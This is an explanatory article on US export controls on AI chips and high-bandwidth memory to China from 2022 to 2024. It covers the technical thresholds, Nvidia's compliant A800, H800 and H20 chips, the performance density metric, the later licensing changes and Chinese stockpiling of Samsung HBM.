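# The Biden administration's AI chip export controls on China, 2022 to 2024

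## Why the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued a rule barring most sales to China of the chips used to train large AI models. BIS rewrote the technical limits in October 2023 and added the memory that such chips need in December 2024. Earlier US controls on Chinese computing had mostly targeted named organisations, but the 2022 rule covered a whole country and a product with a large civilian market. *A Seismic Shift*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the rule as the most expansive export control action in decades.

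### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor specialized for multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, with thousands of small units working at once. Most AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which did similar arithmetic to draw video game images. Training a neural network consists largely of this arithmetic. The computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it, and repeats this many times.

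The A100, a chip that the US company Nvidia launched in 2020, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (NVIDIA, 2021). Training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released the same year, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. One A100 running at full speed would need about thirty years to do that. A thousand would need eleven days at full speed, but several weeks in practice, because real training runs reach only part of a chip's peak speed. Later models needed far more computation, and therefore many thousands of chips.

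Chips working on the same job typically each process a slice of the data or hold a slice of the model, and they must exchange results at every step before the next can begin. If the exchange is slow, expensive processors sit idle. Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips in gigabytes per second (GB/s), therefore matters almost as much as raw speed. In its brochure for servers built on the A100, NVIDIA (2020) put the direct link between chips at 600 GB/s, almost ten times the rate of the ordinary connection inside a server. BIS based its definition of a restricted chip on raw speed and interconnect bandwidth.

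### How export licensing works

American companies can export most goods without a licence. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, set out the exceptions. Each entry on the regulations' control list describes a product in technical terms and lists the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. BIS can also require a licence because of the buyer, by putting a foreign organisation on its Entity List, or because of the intended use, such as missile development.

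How restrictive a licence requirement is depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. BIS may judge them case by case, or it may apply a presumption of denial, which means refusing them unless there is a strong reason to approve. The October 2022 rule applied a presumption of denial to AI chips bound for China, which made the licence requirement close to a ban.

### The administration's reasoning

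On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change of thinking. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (Sullivan, 2022), he told a technology conference that the United States had long been content with a "relative" advantage, following a "sliding scale" on which staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. For foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", he said, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

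Under a sliding scale, the limit rises as American technology improves, so Chinese buyers can always get chips that are a few years old. Under a fixed limit, the gap between the permitted chips and the most advanced ones widens with every product generation. Sullivan also argued that export controls could go beyond prevention by imposing costs on adversaries and wearing down their battlefield capabilities over time. He pointed to the sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, which he credited with "forcing Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment".

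Sullivan's second speech came on 12 October, five days after the rule, when he presented the National Security Strategy at Georgetown University. He called the restrictions "carefully tailored" and summed them up as "small yard, high fence" (White House, 2022). The yard is the set of technologies the government protects, and the height of the fence is how strictly it protects them. He told the audience that the phrase had circulated in think tanks, universities and conferences for years, and that the administration was now putting it into practice.

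The Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, was responsible for turning this into regulation. Within the department, the job fell to Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS. At Georgetown that December, Estevez described "a foundational inflection point as to the role and purpose of export controls", as Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Estevez at CSET* reported. He divided the department's national security role into offence and defence. Offence meant measures such as the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that set aside $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry.

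Estevez's colleague Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, gave a fuller account in a public briefing on 13 October. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) repeated Sullivan's line about the largest possible lead and told exporters that the new measures "seek to accomplish" this. She said AI could speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and could be used in electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. She also cited disinformation campaigns and the use of facial recognition for human rights abuses.

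The reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave in the rule itself are closer to the second half of Kendler's briefing than to the first. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, to design and test weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". It presented the controls as a way to keep American technology out of those uses, and its stated reasons did not include keeping the largest possible lead.

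The two rationales overlap but lead to different policies. If the worry is nuclear weapons design, a chip in a hospital or a video-streaming company is harmless as long as it stays there, but the same chip is a concern if the aim is the largest possible lead in a foundational technology. Much of the later argument about the controls stems from this ambiguity. CSIS's *Allied Perspectives on Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) reconciled the two by treating military AI as the target and a general restriction on advanced chips as the means, which is probably the fairest reading of what the administration did.

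### From the August letters to the October rule

BIS had already stopped the most important sales before it published anything. Its regulations allow it to tell a company privately, by letter, that certain exports now need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that a military user will obtain them. BIS rarely uses these "is informed" letters, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022). Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022. It covered the A100, its forthcoming successor the H100, and any future Nvidia chip that matched or beat the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip data rate, according to the company's stock exchange filing, quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, as McGregor reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I.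 chip sales* (2022). Its rival AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI250 chips.

A letter binds only the company that receives it. The October rule turned the same idea into law for everyone by adding an entry numbered 3A090 to the control list. A chip fell under 3A090 if it met both parts of a test:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, adding up both directions and all connections. Traffic with the chip's own working memory did not count.
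- Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of those operations, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying speed by bit length puts different number formats on a common scale, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a chip's speed in one format rather than another. A chip can usually do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, because each operation is about half the work. BIS told exporters to use whichever format gave the highest product, to take the manufacturer's advertised maximum, and to ignore "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised figure.

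The figures in NVIDIA's datasheet give the following results for the A100.

| Number format | Peak speed (TOPS) | Bit length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point, on the chip's matrix units | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |
| 32-bit floating point | 19.5 | 32 | 624 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |

The A100's highest product, 4,992, exceeds the limit by 4 per cent. Its NVLink connection runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the interconnect threshold, so BIS clearly set the limits to cover this chip.

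The rule also covered only chips that met both conditions. Kendler had told exporters that the measures would catch "only" the most advanced chips, and requiring both conditions served that purpose. But it also left an obvious gap, because a chip with any amount of computing power fell outside 3A090 if its interconnect ran below 600 GB/s. Nvidia was soon selling the A800 and H800 in China on that basis.

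### Reaching goods and people outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a control limited to goods leaving American ports would have missed most of the trade. BIS therefore relied on foreign direct product rules, which extend US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. It created one rule for chips that meet the 3A090 test and are bound for China, and another for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a machine of at least 100 petaflops (100 thousand trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers) within a set physical volume. It also widened an existing rule to cover foreign-made goods sold to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii and several national supercomputing centres.

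The chip rule applied to Chinese designs as well as American ones. A Chinese company that designed a processor above the limits now needed a licence to have it made in a foreign factory and shipped to China. BIS justified this by citing cases in which the Chinese military had obtained chips designed by Chinese firms.

About half of the rule dealt with chip manufacturing inside China. BIS added to the control list a set of specialised machines that deposit thin layers of metal. It also required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even ordinary parts, if the exporter knew it was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. Advanced chips meant logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below, and NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more. An exporter who did not know what the factory could make also needed a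 licence.

The limits on US persons drew particular attention. From 12 October, they needed a licence to help advanced Chinese chip factories, even to service foreign-made equipment that contained nothing American. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

BIS eased the rules for some companies. It reviewed licence applications for factories in China owned by American or allied companies case by case, instead of presuming denial. It gave a temporary licence, valid until 7 April 2023, to companies that used Chinese plants only to assemble or test chips for customers elsewhere. BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year from the whole package, 1,600 of them from the controls on chips and the computers containing them.

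### A whole country or only its military

Most Chinese buyers of AI chips were not military. When news of the letters broke, McGregor pointed out that the restrictions might hold back progress in other fields. In principle, BIS could have kept refusing sales to military buyers and allowed sales to everyone else.

BIS said it could no longer tell civilian and military uses apart. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government works to remove the barriers that separate the defence industry from civilian research and commerce. Older US controls on support for weapons programmes generally applied only when a seller knew that the goods would go to a forbidden use, so they were less effective when the seller could not find out. This problem is worse for AI chips than for most goods, because a data centre can train a translation model one week and run missile simulations the next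 on the same hardware.

There was some evidence for the concern. According to ISDP (2023), a policy brief from a Stockholm institute, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown found in June 2022 that the Chinese military had used American-designed AI chips. This shows that some chips reached the military under the old system, but not what share did. Without that figure, nobody can say how much civilian loss the country-wide rule imposed for each military use it prevented. The case for a country-wide rule is strongest if even a few thousand chips in military hands matter, which is plausible for weapons design but less clear for large-scale AI. Fortune (2023) cited an estimate by Yin Qi, Megvii's chief executive, that China had only about 40,000 A100s in total.

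### Acting alone

The United States imposed the controls without its allies. This was risky, especially for chipmaking equipment, because Japanese and Dutch companies are among the main suppliers. If they had replaced American sellers, the US industry would have lost its Chinese customers and China would have lost very little. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, had recommended that the three countries adopt a joint policy of presumptively denying export licenses for such equipment.

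Kendler conceded that multilateral controls work better than unilateral ones and promised to take the new equipment limits to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023. The Arrangement coordinates export controls among some forty countries, but it decides by consensus and includes Russia. Quick agreement there was unlikely in 2022, and waiting for allies could have taken years.

Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join the controls in late January 2023. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal Are Hiding in Plain Sight* judged that the gamble of going first had paid off, but noted that some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because details remained open. Taiwan had already said publicly that it would support enforcement. The outcome supports the decision to go first more than the reasoning behind it, since the move "could have backfired disastrously",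 in CSIS's words, if the Japanese and Dutch governments had chosen differently. The risk was smaller for the controls on chips, because Nvidia and AMD were American and the direct product rules applied to the factories that made their chips.

### No warning

Sullivan had promised in September that industry would have a chance to give its views "at the right time". That chance came after BIS had issued the rule. BIS used an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has answered public comments. The equipment controls applied on the day of the announcement and the chip controls two weeks later, on 21 October. Comments were due by 12 December.

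The rule was rushed and left some terms undefined. Companies sent BIS more than a hundred questions within days, some about those terms, and Kendler advised people to submit questions of that kind as comments.

BIS defended the timing by citing a legal exemption for military and foreign affairs and an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. It did not spell out what harm a delay would have done, but its main fear was presumably stockpiling. If it had published a draft rule with a sixty-day comment period, every Chinese buyer would have known which chips to order and by what date. Even the actual timetable left a little time for further shipments. Computer makers had received no letters in August, and when one of them asked whether it could keep shipping machines with restricted chips to China until 21 October, Kendler confirmed that it could. BIS therefore had the stronger argument on stockpiling,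 but that does not excuse the undefined terms, because it could have tested its definitions on a few companies in confidence.

### Too early, and the risk of substitution

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the most persistent case against the controls. In May 2023 he complained that they left American chipmakers working with "our hands tied behind our back", according to Fortune. His longer-run argument, which Fortune (2025) summarised, is that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior local chips before October 2022, but the controls left them no choice, and their money went to local engineers who could use it to improve the next version. Huang had sales at stake, but the mechanism he described is real.

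The administration could reply that China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry and had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2030, so continued American sales would at most have slowed a programme that was under way. It could also point out that the same rule controlled equipment and personnel so that China could not make at home the chips it could no longer buy. BIS also kept some flexibility in licensing. Kendler said that licensing officers would consider foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

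The two sides disagree mostly about how soon AI will have military and economic value. If that value arrives within a few years, a control that delays China for those years is worth a great deal, even if it ends with a stronger Chinese industry. If it arrives slowly, the United States has used its leverage too early and given a competitor a protected home market. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, nobody had the evidence to settle the question. Huawei's later chip output is directly relevant to it.

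### The size of the yard

Critics also came to doubt the "small yard" slogan, which implied limited restrictions, because the list of restricted items kept growing. By the autumn of 2024, BIS had rewritten the chip rule to cover more products, and the administration had moved to restrict Chinese software in connected cars.

Sullivan returned to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 23 October 2024 to answer questions about his economic policy. Brookings' transcript, *Jake Sullivan on the US International Economic Agenda* (2024), records four things he said officials consider before imposing a control. They ask whether a technology is or will become foundational to national security. They ask where the United States has a distinct advantage that competitors will try hardest to overcome, and where it is behind and vulnerable to coercion. They also consider whether competitors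 have ready substitutes, at home or from other countries, and how broad a coalition could sustain the control. He treated the measures on cars separately, as a way to protect data and infrastructure. He said that, compared with commerce as a whole, "the yard is small and we're not looking to expand it needlessly".

This was a fair description of how little trade was affected, since most trade with China went on as before, but it was a weak limit on the controls. None of the four questions caps the number of technologies that can be restricted, and the one about what will become foundational gives officials grounds to add more whenever the technology advances. The question about substitutes does partly address Huang's objection, because it gives officials a reason not to restrict what China can already make. The word "needlessly" left the decision to the officials who were writing the controls,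 and less than six weeks after the speech they extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

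## The A800, the H800 and the October 2023 thresholds

Nvidia stayed outside the October 2022 limits by slowing the links between its chips. In November 2022 it confirmed it was selling the A800, a version of the A100 for China, and in March 2023 it confirmed the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. According to Lenovo's product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, the A800 differed from the A100 only in the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips.

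The table compares the 80-gigabyte server-board versions of the A100 and A800 with the plug-in card versions of the H100 and H800. The speeds exclude sparsity.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 312 | 756 | 756 |
| 8-bit speed | 624 | 624 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| Speed × bit length (2022 limit: 4,800) | 4,992 | 4,992 | 12,104 | 12,104 |
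| 64-bit speed on matrix units | 19.5 | 19.5 | 51 | under 1 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,039 | 2,039 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Ordinary server connection (GB/s) | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| All links together (2022 limit: 600) | 664 | 464 | 728 | 528 |

The H800's processing speed was two and a half times the limit, but the chip remained legal because its links added up to 528 GB/s, below the bandwidth limit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the chips inside the A800 and H800 as basically identical to the restricted ones. The H800 also lost most of its 64-bit speed, presumably because BIS had defined supercomputers partly by that measure. Scientific simulation needs 64-bit arithmetic, but AI training hardly uses it.

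The cut in NVLink speed was deeper for the H100's server-board version, which large training clusters use. Lenovo Press's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists that version's speed as 900 GB/s, so the drop to 400 GB/s reduced it by more than half.

### Why slower links cost so little

Slower links delay training only while chips are waiting for data. If a cluster of A100s spends 15 per cent of each training step waiting on NVLink, cutting the link speed by a third would lengthen the wait by half and the whole step by 7.5 per cent. The deeper cut from 900 to 400 GB/s would raise the same 15 per cent wait to about 34 per cent of the original step time, making the step 19 per cent longer. A buyer can make up losses of that size by adding chips.

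Programmers can also reduce the wait. If every chip holds a copy of the model and works on different examples, the chips exchange corrections once per step, and they can start sending the first corrections while still calculating the rest. If each chip holds a few consecutive layers of the model, it passes on only the output of its last layer. Splitting every layer across several chips depends most on NVLink, but engineers can do this sparingly, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its H800s. Using a larger model also shortens the wait relative to the time spent on arithmetic, because doubling the width of the layers roughly quadruples the arithmetic for each word but only doubles the results that chips exchange.

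NVLink mostly connects chips within a server. Data travelling between servers goes through the ordinary connection and a network, and Nvidia did not change that connection.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) came to the same conclusion, writing in its next rule that it had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It had spent much of the intervening year revising the limits with its technical advisory committees, and Chinese companies could buy A800s throughout that time. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the revision as a continuation of the old policy, telling reporters that the goal was "the same goal that has always been" (Tom's Hardware, *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*).

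### The rule of 17 October 2023

The new rule dropped the interconnect bandwidth threshold and kept the limit of 4,800 on speed times bit length, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, exporters measure that area by counting all the logic silicon made with three-dimensional transistors, including its built-in caches, and leaving out separate memory stacks.

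BIS used the two numbers to define two tiers.

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Data centre | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| Data centre | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification |
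| Other, such as gaming | 4,800 or more | any | Notification |

In the lower tier, the exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment, and within 25 days the government either lets the sale go ahead or requires a licence. Gaming chips never fall into the upper tier, regardless of speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, needed a notification for China and nothing for most other destinations. A chip counts as a data-centre product if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres, so a datasheet or press release can be enough to classify it as one.

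The A800 and H800 fell into the upper tier because each had the same TPP as the chip it replaced. According to *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans 2023), a note for the research firm Rhodium Group, Intel's Gaudi2 also fell into that tier, and AMD had to drop the versions of its chips that it had been considering for China. The rule officially took effect on 17 November, but the limits on the fastest chips applied from 23 October. Lenovo withdrew its A800 products three days later.

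Because reports had shown Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad, BIS also extended the licence requirement for upper-tier chips to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It generally presumed approval there, unless the destination or the country where the buyer had its headquarters was under a US arms embargo. A company with its headquarters in China now needed a licence for these chips anywhere in the world. CSET gave the example of H100s bound for Saudi Arabia, where BIS would probably approve a sale to a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud and refuse one to a subsidiary of Alibaba. Chinese companies could still legally rent time on chips that somebody else owned.

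The rule also required factories to investigate whether a customer's chip was restricted if its design would go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

### What performance density measures

BIS worried that Chinese buyers would replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A lower TPP limit would have covered the smaller chips, but CSET pointed out that a limit of 1,600 on its own would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards that nobody wanted to control.

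Density solves this because it stays the same when a manufacturer divides a design into pieces. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04. A third of an A100 would have a TPP of 1,664 and an area of 275 square millimetres, so its density would be the same. BIS set the limit just below that, at 5.92, so the smaller chip needs a licence too. A quarter of an A100 would not need one, since its TPP of 1,248 is under the floor of 1,600. But a manufacturer could not avoid the rule by putting four of them on one circuit board, because the rule counts everything on the board together.

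Goujon and Kleinhans worked out both numbers for a range of chips.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (server board) | 15,832 | 19.45 | Upper |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Upper |
| Google TPUv4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | Upper, on density alone |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Lower |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Neither |

Density roughly indicates how modern a chip is, because newer designs and factories fit more computing into the same area. It doesn't measure memory or the links between chips. The area used to calculate it also includes idle silicon, so a manufacturer can lower an advanced chip's density by switching off part of it.

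The limits leave little room for a data-centre chip that needs neither a licence nor a notification. If its TPP is 2,400 or more, its density must be below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. That is nearly twice the area of an A100 and too large for a single die made with standard equipment. If its TPP is just under 2,400, its density must be below 3.2, which requires about 750 square millimetres. The fastest practical chip outside both tiers was therefore a very large die with a TPP slightly below 2,400.

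### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, matched that description. Widely reported specifications put its speed at about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of 2,368, and Del Sozzo and colleagues' calculations imply about 2,375. Goujon and Kleinhans's figures imply that the H100, which belongs to the same family, has a die of 814 square millimetres. If the H20's die is the same size, its density is 2.91.

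The H20 was 1.3 per cent under the lower tier's TPP limit of 2,400 and 9 per cent under its density limit of 3.2. It had to stay below both because the density limit applies from a TPP of 1,600, and the H20's TPP was 2,368.

For training, the H20 was much weaker than the H800. It had 15 per cent of the peak speed of a server-board H100, so a buyer needed almost seven H20s to match one H100, along with the space, power and networking to run them. Buyers could still combine many chips, but the density limit made this expensive.

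When a chip runs a finished model, it has to read the model's internal numbers from memory to produce each word of an answer, but it does comparatively little arithmetic on them. The H20's memory bandwidth is reportedly about 4,000 GB/s, against 3,350 for the server-board H100. For a model with 70 billion such numbers, stored in 8 bits each, an H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read them all, and an H100 needs about 21. The arithmetic takes the H20 less than half a millisecond. The H20, which BIS allowed, would therefore be slightly faster for a single user than the banned H100.

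The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the model's weights once and use them for every user. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck for the H20 at around 37 simultaneous users, and for the H100 at nearly 300. Large services that group their requests well would still prefer the H100. But the H20 was a good chip for running models, and the October 2023 limits did not measure how well a chip did that.

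### Fixed numbers or moving ones

Exporters generally want numerical limits, because an engineer can check a design against them before the company spends money on it. Companies that commented on the 2022 rule wanted the numbers to be clearer. One complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and BIS rewrote the formula in response. But designers can also use published limits to work out exactly what to build, and Nvidia twice produced a compliant chip within months.

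The government can instead make companies expect the limits to tighten. Goujon and Kleinhans read the October 2023 rule as a warning to chip designers not to bother developing high-performance products for China, because later rules would cover them. Raimondo said much the same in December 2023, when she promised that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". Such a threat only deters companies that believe it, and the others will design the chip anyway. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with the October 2023 rule, stayed legal until April 2025.

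If the limits keep changing, a company that cannot predict the next one may also give up sales that the government would have allowed, and foreign customers may decide that American suppliers are unreliable. The lower tier was a compromise that gave BIS 25 days to review chips near the limit without banning them. But as CSET noted, nobody outside the government knew what standard officials would apply to those notifications, so exporters could not predict the outcome when making plans.

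Del Sozzo and colleagues used a dataset of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips to test which designs the limits permit. They compared the fastest exportable chip under each set of limits with Nvidia's B300, the fastest chip on sale in the United States in 2025. Under the 2022 limits, the B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the best exportable chip. Under the limits in force in 2025, which kept the October 2023 figures for processors, the ratio was 23.6. The gap between the B300 and the H20 in TPP per dollar was smaller, at 5.16 times. They also pointed out that the limits ignore the size and speed of memory.

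These results suggest that fixed numbers were a smaller problem than the choice of what to measure. Companies will build up to any published limit, and that does little harm if the limit measures what the government cares about. The 2022 rule exempted chips with slow enough links, but link speed mattered less than BIS thought, so the A800 was almost as useful as the A100. The 2023 rule measured computation, and the chip Nvidia built to fit it was poor at training. But the rule failed to make the chip poor at running models, because BIS set no limit on memory bandwidth. A fixed limit on computation also served Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead.

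### From the H20 ban to case-by-case licences

The Trump administration closed the gap in the rules on memory bandwidth in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The administration gave no public notice, which created the uncertainty that exporters had feared from discretionary controls. Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and commitments that it could no longer use.

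The administration reversed itself in July and said it would grant licences. In August it agreed to grant them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported sales of the chip of only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 has the same peak computing speed as the server-board H100 and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into regulation on 15 January. It left the October 2023 thresholds in place, so these chips still need a licence for China, but it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two new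 limits:

- a TPP of less than 21,000
- a total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 GB/s.

NVIDIA lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers with sparsity. Halving that and multiplying by eight gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit that excluded the A100. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s. The B300, with a TPP of roughly 56,000 using Del Sozzo and colleagues' ratios, remains far outside.

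The rule also caps a company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the amount it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap applies to each product separately.

Applicants must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States, so a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. BIS also kept that presumption for chips going to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries.

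The rule replaced a near-ban on the H200 with case-by-case licensing by BIS. The H20 is also below both of the new limits, but its licence requirement came from the April 2025 order, not the thresholds. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

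## The December 2024 memory controls and China's own AI chips

The 2022 and 2023 limits applied to processors, so a Chinese company that designed its own AI chip could still import the memory for it. Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, relied mostly on memory from Samsung. On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted sales of such memory to China.

### What high-bandwidth memory does

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory chips, known as DRAM, connected by tiny vertical wires called through-silicon vias. A packaging plant then mounts the stack beside the processor on a shared piece of silicon, which has room for far more connections than a circuit board.

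A processor sits idle when memory can't supply data fast enough. A server-board H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To be fully used, it must perform about 590 operations for every byte it reads. With a tenth of the memory bandwidth, it would need 5,900 operations per byte, and its arithmetic units would sit idle on most work. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* noted that no company spending billions of dollars on a data centre can tolerate processors that are idle 90 per cent of the time. HBM accounts for about half the cost of an H100, according to the analyst Ray Wang in *Export Controls and HBM*.

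SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States control 97 per cent of HBM production, measured in silicon wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). All three were already leading DRAM makers, and for years other companies had little reason to enter the business. SK Hynix began developing HBM with AMD in 2013 and earned almost nothing from it at first. Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because it expected the market to stay small. Chinese memory makers skipped the technology, probably for the same reason. Wang blames their late start more on underinvestment than on export controls.

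### The rule of 2 December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to entry 3A090. The rule covers memory whose bandwidth density, a stack's bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit.

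HBM2, the second generation, dates from 2016. A typical stack delivers 256 GB/s and measures about 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or 92 square millimetres:

256 ÷ 92 = 2.8 GB/s per square millimetre

The next version, HBM2E, delivers at least 410 GB/s from about 110 square millimetres, which gives a density of 3.7. As with processors, BIS used density so that designers could not avoid the limit by using more, smaller stacks.

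Exporters need a licence to send this memory to China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo, or to a company headquartered in one of those places, wherever it operates. By default, BIS denies applications to supply Chinese companies and approves applications to supply foreign companies operating in China.

A licence exception covers memory stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, which includes typical HBM2 but not HBM2E. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country, sell directly to the chip's designer and ship the memory straight to the packaging plant. The finished product must stay below the limits for AI processors, so a Chinese company could use HBM2 in a networking chip but not in a restricted AI chip. If the plant does not belong to an American or allied company, it must return the finished chips to the seller,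 who counts the stacks inside and must investigate if more than 1 per cent are missing. Officials told CSIS that they meant to leave HBM2 on sale under these conditions.

The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips extends the limit to Korean memory, because SK Hynix and Samsung use American manufacturing equipment. Without the rule, BIS would have stopped only Micron's sales to China, and Samsung could have kept its Chinese customers. Samsung had the most to lose, since Wang estimated that China accounted for 20 per cent of its HBM revenue in 2024, while SK Hynix and Micron sold mostly to Nvidia and other non-Chinese companies.

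The memory limit does not apply to HBM packaged with a processor, because BIS considered the processor limits sufficient. Nvidia's H20 therefore stayed on sale in China. AI Frontiers reported that several Taiwanese companies exploited the exclusion by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple chips, so that buyers in China could remove it. These shipments may have broken the rule, because the exclusion requires processing to be the package's main function. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded that this trade had stopped, based on the suppliers' revenues returning to normal.

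BIS also restricted more chipmaking equipment, including machines that etch through-silicon vias. It claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made machines containing even one chip made with US technology, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with equivalent controls. A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

### The stockpile

Signals from the US government gave Chinese buyers nine months of warning before the announcement, according to AI Frontiers. Exporters then had until 31 December to comply.

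The most often quoted estimate, from Patel and colleagues, is that Chinese companies obtained 7 million Samsung stacks in that final month. They estimated that China acquired 13 million stacks in all, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. AI Frontiers repeated the 7 million figure but attributed all 13 million stacks to Samsung.

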